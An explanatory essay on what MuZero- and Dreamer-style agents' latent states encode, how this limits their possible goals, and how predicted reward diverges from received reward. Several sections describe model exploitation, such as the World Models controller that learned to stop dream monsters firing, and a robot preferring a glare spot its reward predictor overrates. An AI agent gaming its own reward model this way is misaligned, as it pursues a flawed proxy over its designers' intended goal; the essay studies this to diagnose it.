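MuZero and DreamerV3 can pursue one outcome over another only if their latent states differ between the two, because their reward, value and policy networks get no other information about the world. If the warehouse robot's encoder produces the same vector for a crate on the pad and a crate just beside it, no change to the reward predictor could make the robot pursue the first over the second. The closest goal it could have is a crate on or near the pad.

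The latent state therefore limits which goals the agent can have, but it does not determine which one the agent has, because the networks that take it as input may ignore much of what it contains.

### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model must get right if its only job is to support planning by value. They define a model $m = (r, p)$ as a reward function and a transition rule. A model and a policy $\pi$ together give a Bellman operator, which takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and looks one step ahead:

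$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \big]$$

Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of such functions. Take two models, $m$ with operator $\mathcal{T}$ and $\tilde m$ with operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}$. They are value equivalent for these sets exactly when the two operators always give the same result:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{whenever } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

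An agent that uses only those policies and functions cannot tell the models apart. Adding policies or functions rules out more models, and including every policy and every function leaves only the true model.

Grimm and colleagues also compared this way of learning a model with the usual one, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. They tested models of limited capacity on small problems such as a four-room gridworld and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. A small network that has to predict every transition uses capacity on details that don't affect value, so there is a practical reason to let an agent's model leave them out.

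Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, weakened the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them the same value function as the environment does:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

This condition is the limit of the earlier one as one applies the Bellman operator more and more times. Many different models can satisfy it, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Any policy that is optimal in one of those models is also optimal in the environment. For this result, $\Pi$ only needs to contain every deterministic policy.

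Suppose the robot earns the same reward for red crates as for blue ones, and colour affects nothing else. Its latent state can omit colour and its values will still be correct. A model that tracks colour can predict anything about it, even that crates change colour at every step, without making the values wrong. This holds only for policies that ignore colour, since the value of a policy that delivers red crates and abandons blue ones depends on colour. A robot whose latent state omits colour can't carry out such a policy, but it doesn't need to, because some optimal policy ignores colour.

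Omitting colour from the latent state becomes a problem if the warehouse task later rewards only blue crates. The encoder would then have to change, because retraining the reward predictor alone would not help when its input doesn't contain the colour.

**A lift that stops on the wrong floor.** A goods lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. Whatever the robot does there, it receives a reward of 4 on floor 1 or 8 on floor 3, and the shift ends. There is also a floor 2, worth 6, where this lift never stops. The robot's model predicts that the lift always goes to floor 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of entering the lift is

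$$\text{environment: } 0.9\,(0.5\times 4 + 0.5\times 8) = 5.4 \qquad\qquad \text{model: } 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$$

The robot's later choices don't affect the reward, so the model gives the correct value for every policy and is properly value equivalent. It is not value equivalent for all functions. For the function that is 1 on floor 2 and 0 elsewhere, the environment's operator returns 0 for entering the lift, and the model's returns 0.9.

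If the reward on floor 2 dropped to 0, the model's value for the lift would be 0, although the true value would still be 5.4. The wrong transition is harmless only when the rewards offset its error. Grimm and colleagues found similar errors in their four-room gridworld, where one of their properly value-equivalent models contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the environment, yet its values were correct for every policy.

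### What MuZero's loss requires

For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^{\text{MuZero}}(S_t)\big] \;\ge\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \big\rVert^2$$

for some constant $C > 0$. The right-hand side is the error that appears when the model runs forward $K$ steps under the policy $\pi$ and then uses that policy's true value. Training that makes the loss small must also make this error small. The proof assumes squared errors, treats the search's value estimates as equal to the value network's, and requires that the value errors not be concentrated in a few states.

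The result covers only the policy that generated the training data, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. If $\Pi$ leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may estimate that policy's value incorrectly, and planning with the model may produce a worse one. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by also training the model on stored past policies and their value functions. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

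MuZero's policy target, which the simplified loss leaves out, forces the latent state to make further distinctions. A crate to the robot's left and one equally far to its right have the same value but call for opposite turns, so a latent state that merged the two situations could not predict which turn the search would choose. Nothing similar forces it to record the crate's colour or the texture of the floor. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to invent the internal rules that lead to the most accurate planning.

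### What MuZero's latent states contain in practice

A network may record more than its loss requires. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity. They gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers and projected it into three dimensions.

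The representation function took the car's position and velocity as input. The latent space preserved the map of these two quantities, with some regions stretched and others compressed, although no term of MuZero's loss required it. The distances changed to suit the task. States of high and low value are often close together in the true map but were far apart in the latent space, because the car needs a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. MountainCar is a favourable case for preserving the true state, since the time to the goal depends on both position and velocity. It gives little evidence about whether the latent state records facts that don't affect value.

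de Vries and colleagues also followed a successful run in two ways. They encoded every observation with the representation function, and they encoded only the first one and let the dynamics function predict the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but they ran through different regions of the latent space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's loss has no term that holds them together. In the warehouse, a crate on the pad could have one vector when the robot's camera shows it and another when the search predicts it. The reward and value networks would have to learn the right output for both.

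In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a MuZero agent on each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They gave each agent an extra network, a decoder, that reconstructs the board or screen from the latent state. For the three Atari games, they also added a loss that pulls predicted latent states towards encoded ones.

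The agents played about as well as versions without a decoder:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder's errors helped shape the latent state during training, and they were weighted 25 times as heavily in Atari as in the board games. The latent state of an ordinary MuZero agent may therefore record less than the latent states of these agents did.

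For positions typical of late training, the decoder placed the stones correctly and got the outlines of Atari screens right, with small errors such as blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and a missing ball in Breakout. For positions from early training, which the final network rarely encountered, it drew extra stones and left out bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong.

The ball is missing from the decoded pictures of Breakout, but an agent that averages 359 points is almost certainly responding to it, so the latent state probably encodes the ball in some form that the decoder doesn't reproduce. Failing to decode something is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but the agent's choices may still not depend on it.

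### Drift, and how search copes with it

Guei and colleagues then had the dynamics function predict up to 20 steps ahead without new observations. Board positions stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred at 20. In the Atari games the errors came sooner, especially for small moving objects and the score display. When the dynamics function ran for a whole game, the decoded board games still followed the real ones. The decoded Atari games stayed close to the real ones only if the prediction started five steps earlier, which is as far as MuZero predicts in training.

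The search also reached impossible positions. In Gomoku, it placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won. The decoded pictures of these positions were blurry. As with the lift, the predicted result was still accurate despite the wrong state, in this case for about ten steps past the end of the game.

Search averages the values of many positions, and this is how Guei and colleagues explain why MuZero plays well with inaccurate latent states. Write each estimate for action $i$ as the true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$. After $n_i$ visits, the search's average is

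$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

If the average error goes to zero, the search still settles on the best action. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive predictions gave a much smaller error than a single prediction, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, the error stayed within bounds, but averaging made no real difference, which suggests a steady bias.

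Averaging can't remove a steady bias. A bias that is the same for all actions doesn't matter because it leaves their ranking unchanged, but a bias in favour of one action remains however many simulations are run. So the search makes the choice of move less sensitive to errors, but the latent states remain inaccurate. More search helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored near the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors from deep in the tree had accumulated.

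### What reconstruction keeps and loses

DreamerV3's latent state must let a decoder reconstruct the observation, so the loss favors keeping anything that affects many pixels, whether or not it matters to the task. Another part of the loss makes the encoder's output easier to predict, which discourages detail because a state that records nothing is the easiest to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch this part off whenever the mismatch between the encoder's output and the prediction falls below about 1.44 bits. They say the right balance depends on the environment, because complex 3D scenes contain detail that is unnecessary for control and need more simplification, while in some games a single pixel can matter.

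A latent state trained by reconstruction can record small objects poorly. *MuDreamer* tested this on 20 simulated control tasks by replacing the plain background with videos of driving cars. Its agent learns a latent state by predicting reward, continuation, value and the action it has just taken, with no reconstruction signal.

| Average score | Random actions | DreamerV3 | MuDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
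| 20 tasks, plain background | 47.9* | 739.6 | 784.7 |
| 20 tasks, video background | 47.9 | 83.6 | 517.0 |
| Catching a ball in a cup, video background | 31.5 | 27.9 | 904.5 |

*Measured with the video background; random actions ignore the picture.

With the videos playing, images decoded from DreamerV3's latent states showed the background but not the body the agent was supposed to control. The test used a reimplementation of DreamerV3 and three training runs per task, so the exact gap is uncertain, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a drop from 740 to 84. A Dreamer agent in a busy warehouse could similarly record passing forklifts well and the crate badly.

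Dropping reconstruction has risks. Without the value and action predictions, MuDreamer's average score on plain backgrounds fell from 784.7 to 505.4. Without a normalisation step in the encoder, its features became constant on some tasks, and an agent with constant features can't have any goal that depends on what it observes. On a pole-swinging task with rare rewards, DreamerV3, which reconstructs its observations, outscored MuDreamer 792.9 to 582.0. This fits the idea that reconstruction provides a training signal when reward seldom does.

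MuDreamer's latent states also contained more information than its loss required. A decoder trained separately, without affecting the latent states, easily reconstructed simple scenes from them. So an agent trained without reconstruction may well record the colour of the crates, though its training doesn't guarantee it.

In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) replaced reconstruction with predicting the encoder's output for the next observation. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, makes this prediction from the history of latent states and actions. On four navigation tasks in 3D rooms, where the agent has to remember what it saw earlier, NE-Dreamer clearly outscored DreamerV3 with equal model size and training. Most of the advantage disappeared when they trained the model to match the current observation's encoding instead. On standard control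 tasks, NE-Dreamer roughly equalled DreamerV3.

Bredis and colleagues then froze the latent states of several agents and trained a decoder on each agent's states. In the frames they show, NE-Dreamer's states preserve the relevant object in a room over time. In Dreamer's states, the object appears and later fades, although the scene hasn't changed. These are selected images with no score, but they suggest that Dreamer's latent state can lose the object the agent should be heading for. The researchers leave open whether their method would work where fine visual detail is important.

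| Agent | What shapes the latent state | More likely to be kept | More likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Whatever changes the return or the best move | Differences that never affected either in training |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, reward, continuation, predictability | Large and predictable parts of the image, relevant or not | Small objects, especially in a busy scene |
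| MuDreamer | Reward, continuation, value, past actions, predictability | What affects return and what the agent's own actions change | Background, and much else when reward is rare |
| NE-Dreamer | Next encoding, reward, continuation, predictability | Things that persist and help predict what comes next | Possibly fine detail |

### Rewards that depend on the past

Some rewards depend on facts that no longer show in the current observation. In the Minecraft diamond task, the agent gets a reward of +1 for each of 12 milestones, once per episode. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copies DreamerV3's settings, lists them: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a furnace, three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron), cobblestone, iron ore, an iron ingot and a diamond. An agent standing empty-handed in front of a tree gets 1 for collecting a log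 at the start of the episode, but 0 if it has already collected one and made it into planks.

To predict this reward, the latent state must record which milestones have already been rewarded, which takes 12 yes-or-no entries. With that record, the reward is again a function of the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. Suppose the record were missing and one in five logs in the training data had been the first of its episode. The best prediction would then be 0.2 for every log, and, ignoring discounting, five more logs would have the same predicted reward as a new tool. An agent with the record pursues the *first* log, and whether a log is the first depends on the episode's history rather than on the tree.

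DreamerV3 can carry such a record in the recurrent part of its latent state. Imagined trajectories also update that part, so an imagined first log can lower the predicted reward for the next one. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* reports that DreamerV3 averaged a return of 9.1 out of 12, which shows that it moves on from one milestone to the next but doesn't prove that it remembers them. If designers include the record in the observation, for example as the largest number of each item the player has held so far, the encoder only has to copy it.

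Remembering events for a long time is harder to learn. Bredis and colleagues, whose settings largely follow DreamerV3's, train on stretches of 64 steps. In Minecraft that is about three seconds of an episode that can last 30 minutes, so an error in the predicted reward for a second log can't be traced back directly to a first log cut ten minutes earlier. The Atari version of MuZero has a stricter limit because its encoder receives only the last 32 screens and actions. An older event can affect its predictions only if some trace of it is still visible in those inputs. Dreamer 4 avoids part of the problem by giving the reward predictor an indicator of the current task, so the agent can get its next task from a list of prompts instead of having to remember it.

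### When the representation changes

The encoder keeps changing during training, so the same latent vector may stand for different things at different points in training. Suppose a latent state has two entries. The first is 1 when a crate is on the pad, the second is 1 when the lamp is on, and the reward predictor outputs the first entry. After more training, the encoder might swap the two entries. If the reward predictor did not change, it would then output 1 when the lamp is on.

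MuZero and DreamerV3 prevent this by training the reward predictor along with the encoder. The recorded rewards keep the two consistent with each other, but the goal can still change. If the lamp and crate always appeared together in the recordings, a predictor that uses the crate fits as well as one that uses the lamp, so relearning could replace one with the other without raising the loss.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the states of their own model, which he calls an ontology. If such an agent replaces its model, its old goal may be undefined in the new one. He proposes looking for probabilistic maps between the old and new states that make the two models behave as similarly as possible, then using those maps to translate the goal. This is easy for a robot that learns to tell red crates from blue ones,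 because both inherit the value of "crate". It is harder if the old state "crate on the pad" splits into "flat on the pad" and "hanging over the edge". The map may assign both to the old state because they behaved alike, even though the designers want only one of them.

MuZero and Dreamer can solve this problem more simply while they still receive reward, because each new reward can correct the reward predictor. The next reward shows whether an overhanging crate counts, at least by the overhead camera's standard. The problem returns if the encoder keeps learning without reward. Dreamer's reconstruction loss needs only observations, so a deployed robot could keep refining its latent state with nothing to correct its reward predictor. Dreamer 4 avoids this during imagination training by freezing the network that produces the representation.

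In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world, such as objects and other people. People want the things themselves to be a certain way, not merely to believe that they are. So someone who builds an agent has to find out what those variables correspond to in the world or in the agent's model, and some may have no counterpart. For example, "a crate on the pad" is a variable in the designers' model, but a MuZero robot could plan well with a latent state in which no component, or simple combination of components, matches it.

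Abram Demski replied in 2021 that readers were using the name for several related problems. The relevant one here is translation between two models. Wentworth's own natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts, offers some hope. The MountainCar result gives the hypothesis little support, because MuZero received position and velocity as input and did not have to discover them. The model with diagonal moves and Dreamer's vanishing bodies are evidence against relying on it. Even when a concept matches well across the two models, the agent's designers still have to connect reward to it. The warehouse robot's reward comes from the camera's reading, so if the robot's latent state recorded both the crate and the reading, it could pursue either.

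## Compare predicted reward with reward received

A latent state that records the crate's position gives the reward predictor something to work with, but its predictions can still be wrong. The basic check is to score the same policy twice, once in the world model and once in the environment, and look at the gap. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average return that the model predicts for a policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ for the average return that the policy earns in the environment, with the same starting points and discount. The gap is

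$$\Delta(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The comparison has to cover policies the agent might switch to, as well as the one it follows now, because the gap for a single policy doesn't show how the model ranks it against the others. If the warehouse robot's model overrates every policy by 20, it still ranks them correctly, and a robot that picks the policy with the highest predicted return picks the best one. But suppose the model predicts 60 for delivering crates, which earns 58, and 90 for parking beside the glare on the wet floor, which earns nothing. The robot then parks, even though the prediction for delivering crates was off by only 2. This is model exploitation: the agent prefers a policy because the learned model wrongly ranks it above a better one.

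The gap between predicted and received reward also shows where to look for evidence of what the agent pursues. An agent that pursues predicted reward and one that pursues whatever earns the reward can behave differently only where that gap is large.

The check can be simple. The blog post *world models experiments* (2018) gives instructions for running an agent that plays the video game Doom. One command runs the trained agent 100 times in the real game and averages the scores. Changing one word runs the same agent in a copy of the game that a neural network generates.

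### An agent trained in its own dream

That agent comes from an experiment that made model exploitation widely known. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a game in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The game gives no explicit reward, so they scored the agent by the number of time steps it survived, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the agent averages more than 750 time steps over 100 consecutive attempts.

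Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second, recurrent network to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die. Together the two networks could generate whole episodes, which Ha and Schmidhuber call dreams. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters only in these dreams, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for the parameters that kept the agent alive longest.

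In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. In others, it moved so that fireballs went out as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. The model only approximates the game, so some of its trajectories break the game's rules. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory, so it could learn actions that pushed that state into a favourable condition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

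To make such tricks harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model samples the next state. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
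| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 | |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored nearly perfectly in the dream but slightly worse than random play in the game. With so little randomness, the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every controller would have scored perfectly there, so training could not select for better ones. Scoring a random controller in the dream would have revealed this fault, but the fireball trick shows up only when one scores the controller that learned it.

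At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the game than in the dream, because the extra randomness had made the dream harder than the game. The gap was smallest at 1.30, but the agent trained there scored lower in the game than the one trained at 1.15. A small gap therefore means that the prediction is reliable, but the policy may still be mediocre. Only scores from the real game could show that 1.15 was a better setting than 0.10.

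Like a deployed Dreamer agent, this controller acted without looking ahead, so it carried any habits it had formed in the dream into the game. The experiment was an extreme case because the model was trained only on random play. MuZero and DreamerV3 keep collecting experience with their current policies, which should keep the gap between predicted and received reward smaller.

### How far MuZero's predictions hold

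He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, ran this kind of check on MuZero. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at many points in training. For a given state and a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured

$$\Big| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \Big|$$

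where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the environment delivers after each action and $u_t^k$ is the reward the model predicts for it. The value network plays no part in this sum, so the measure isolates the dynamics function and the reward predictor.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest case because the model learned from it. The error was close to zero over one or a few steps, but it grew steadily up to the longest predictions tested, which were 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. The models had trained on the same numbers of steps. So MuZero's model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

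Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour was becoming more deterministic and its data less varied.

No sensible player would choose many of those sequences, so a third test used only policies the same agent had at other points in its training. Each saved model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the comparison covered only 5 steps. If an agent's model doesn't predict more reward for a better policy, the agent won't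 find that policy by searching further in the model.

He and colleagues removed MuZero's other sources of guidance to see how the errors affect planning. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model and, in a condition called "free search", also gave every action the same prior probability. Free search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the game's true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's probabilities, search improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were modest compared with those from search using the true rules. There was no gain in Breakout.

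These failures concern the dynamics function and the reward predictor. A complete MuZero agent also has a value network and a policy network. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, prediction errors along the trajectories the search explored were smaller when the policy network guided it than when all actions had equal prior weight. The policy network favours actions like those the agent usually takes, which the model predicts most accurately. It therefore saves time and also keeps the search where the model's predictions are better.

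A warehouse robot that has never driven behind the racks will predict the reward there poorly. If its policy network gives that route a low probability, the search will seldom try it, so the poor prediction will seldom matter. A low probability gives only partial protection, though. In the earlier example of two actions, an inflated reward prediction led the search to run 42 of its 50 simulations on an action with a prior probability of only 0.05.

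He and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't apply directly to other algorithms, especially those with extra training losses. They suspect that learning to reconstruct observations may help a model generalise when data is scarce. That would favour Dreamer, but they did not test it.

### States that only the model produces

A reward predictor can be right about every real situation and still mislead the agent. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of Shooter, a simplified video game in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot, and gains 20 for hitting the middle of a target or 10 for hitting it anywhere else. The explosion looks different for each kind of hit. The agent's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of the current one, and the patch is too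 small to include the bullet below the target. So when a bullet hits, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never occurs in the real game.

Data from the real game can't determine what reward the predictor should give for that screen, because the screen never occurs there. Even a reward function that is correct for every real screen could give any number for this one. For planning, the best prediction is probably 20, because the malformed explosion stands for a hit in the middle, but this is true only for this particular faulty model.

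Talvitie's solution is to run the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward predictor to output the environment's reward when its input is the model's state. The quantity to reduce is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, | R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(\tilde s_t, a_t) | \,\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the environment's state and $\tilde s_t$ is the model's state after the same actions. Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. It limits how wrong the model's predicted values can be, provided that the environment is deterministic and the simulated actions don't depend on the state. The states may be wrong as long as the rewards come out right. The usual bound is looser because it counts every wrong state as the largest possible reward error.

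In the experiments, the agent chose each action by simulating 50 random continuations of 20 steps. When the patch was large enough to predict every pixel, the method of training the reward predictor made little difference to the better planners. When the patch was too small, an agent with a hand-written, "perfect" reward function failed, and an agent whose predictor learned only from real screens did poorly. An agent whose predictor learned from screens the model generated did almost as well as one planning with a perfect model, but only if the dynamics model was also trained to stay stable over several steps. In a third version of the game, the middles of the targets moved from side to side, which the model could not predict, and the three kinds of reward predictor ranked in the same order.

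MuZero's reward loss already has roughly Talvitie's form, because its reward predictor trains on latent states that the dynamics function produced. DreamerV3's reward predictor trains on latent states that the encoder computed partly from a real observation, but in imagination it receives latent states from the dynamics predictor. DreamerV3 also trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, which brings the two kinds of state closer, but it never trains the reward predictor against received rewards on states that only imagination produces.

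*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) uses two small counterexamples to show that training on the model's own states also has weaknesses. Both concern a simplified "MuZero loss" that keeps only the errors in predicted reward over several steps.

The first needs an environment with chance in it, so we can reuse the goods lift that stops at random at floor 1 or floor 3, with different rewards. On floor 1 the robot gets a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and on floor 3 the reverse. On floor 2, where the lift never stops, either turn would give ½. In the recorded data the robot turns at random. A model with the correct probabilities samples floor 1 or floor 3, and its predicted reward is wrong by 1 half the time, so its average squared error is ½. A model that always predicts floor 2 is wrong by ½ every time,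 so its average squared error is ¼, and training selects this wrong model. A robot that reads the floor number and makes the rewarded turn gets 1, but the wrong model predicts ½. The simplified loss leaves out MuZero's value network, which is trained on received returns.

In Jiang's second example the environment is deterministic. The agent turns left or right $H$ times, and only the last turn affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The faulty model's state records the whole history of turns. It predicts the reward correctly for every sequence except all right turns, for which it predicts 100. If the recorded turns are random, that sequence comes up on average once in $2^H$ episodes, or about once in a million when $H = 20$. The data can therefore cover every real situation well and still almost never reveal the error. A planner that considered all sequences would choose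 this one, expecting 100 and receiving 0. Models that fit the probability of each next state need far less data to rule out this error.

### Errors about states and errors about reward

A gap between predicted and received reward can have two sources. The model may predict the wrong situation, or the reward predictor may give the wrong number for the right situation. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a crate will stay on a tilted pallet, the robot fails to deliver, but it may still be pursuing crates on the pad. If the reward predictor gives a high number for glare, the mistake is about what counts as success. To separate the two, one can compare predicted and received rewards first for latent states computed from real observations, then for latent states the model predicted several steps ahead. Errors that appear only in the second comparison come from the model's state predictions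 or from the reward predictor's response to states it never trained on.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit on the gap with a separate term for each source:

$$|\Delta(\pi)| \;\le\; H\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} \;+\; H\,\frac{\gamma\kappa L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in predicted reward at any step, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change per unit change in the state, and $\kappa = 1+L_\pi$. If $\gamma = 0.997$, $L_r = 1$, $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$ and both errors are 0.01, the reward term is 3.3 and the dynamics term is about 20. The dynamics term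 is larger in this example because an error in the state affects the reward, the next action and every later state.

The formula applies only if $\gamma\kappa L_f$ is below 1, so that small errors in the state shrink from one step to the next. This fails for a crate balanced on the edge of the pad, where an error of a centimetre decides whether it falls. Jiang describes a related problem in practice. In theory, a model's errors add up only in proportion to the horizon, no worse than in many model-free methods, if error is measured by probabilities. Most deep learning systems instead train their models to make predictions that are close in distance. A predicted image can be close to the real one pixel by pixel and still show an impossible situation. Closeness in distance is enough when similar states have similar values.

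Timor and colleagues tested their limit in 525 artificial configurations, and it held in all of them. But the gap was typically about 1.5% of the maximum the formula allows, so the formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting the size of the gap.

They also measured how the two errors fall with more data, in a synthetic environment with randomly generated dynamics and rewards. Ten times as much data cut the error in predicted reward by a factor of about 9, but the error in predicted states by a factor of only about 1.3. A reward is one number, while a state has many. If MuZero and Dreamer behave similarly, most of the gap between predicted and received reward in a well-trained agent should come from errors in the predicted states. But none of these tests used a MuZero or Dreamer agent, and every reward sample in the synthetic environment was informative. In a game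 that rarely gives reward, the reward predictor has much less to learn from.

Reward errors that vary randomly around the correct value do little lasting harm. Timor and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the rule that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. DreamerV3's actor loss is a variant of it. Such errors leave the average update correct, and using more trajectories reduces the remaining variation. Averaging can't remove a systematic bias, just as it can't in MuZero's search. The error this bias adds to the update depends on how much the agent can change its total bias by changing its policy. If the predictor is 0.3 too high only beside the glare, the bias keeps pushing the robot towards the glare.

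### Why an imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly

How accurate does a model have to be before it ranks all policies correctly? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for large sets of policies, nearly any inaccuracy produces some wrong rankings. It compares two transition rules, $\mathcal T$ for the environment and $\mathcal T'$ for the model, with the same reward function. The pair is exploitable if the set of policies under consideration contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

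$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

In words, $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better according to the model.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy and every policy reachable from it by small enough changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two transition rules $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same value, as the lowest-temperature version of the Doom dream nearly did, or both rank all policies identically.

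The proof compares how a policy's value changes in the environment and in the model as its action probabilities change. At every policy, there is a direction of change that raises the value fastest in the environment and a direction that raises it fastest in the model. If the two directions differ even slightly anywhere in the region, some small change to the probabilities raises the value in one and lowers it in the other. The model then wrongly ranks the policies before and after that change.

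In the remaining case, the directions agree throughout the region. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere. The two rules then rank all policies identically, which is the second exception.

The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The lift model in Jiang's first example falls under the first exception because it always predicts floor 2, where either turn earns ½, and so gives every policy the same value.

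The theorem guarantees that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the two policies could differ in value by a tiny amount, and an agent might never encounter them. So the paper adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts only pairs on which the environment and the model disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ each. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's error, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ give to any set of next states after the same action. Then no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

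$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The paper calls this the safe horizon. With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, it is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91.

The derivation takes two steps. First, a known result limits how much any policy's value can differ between the two rules, and solving the formula above for the tolerance gives the same limit:

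$$B = \frac{H(H-1)}{H - 1 + 1/\delta}$$

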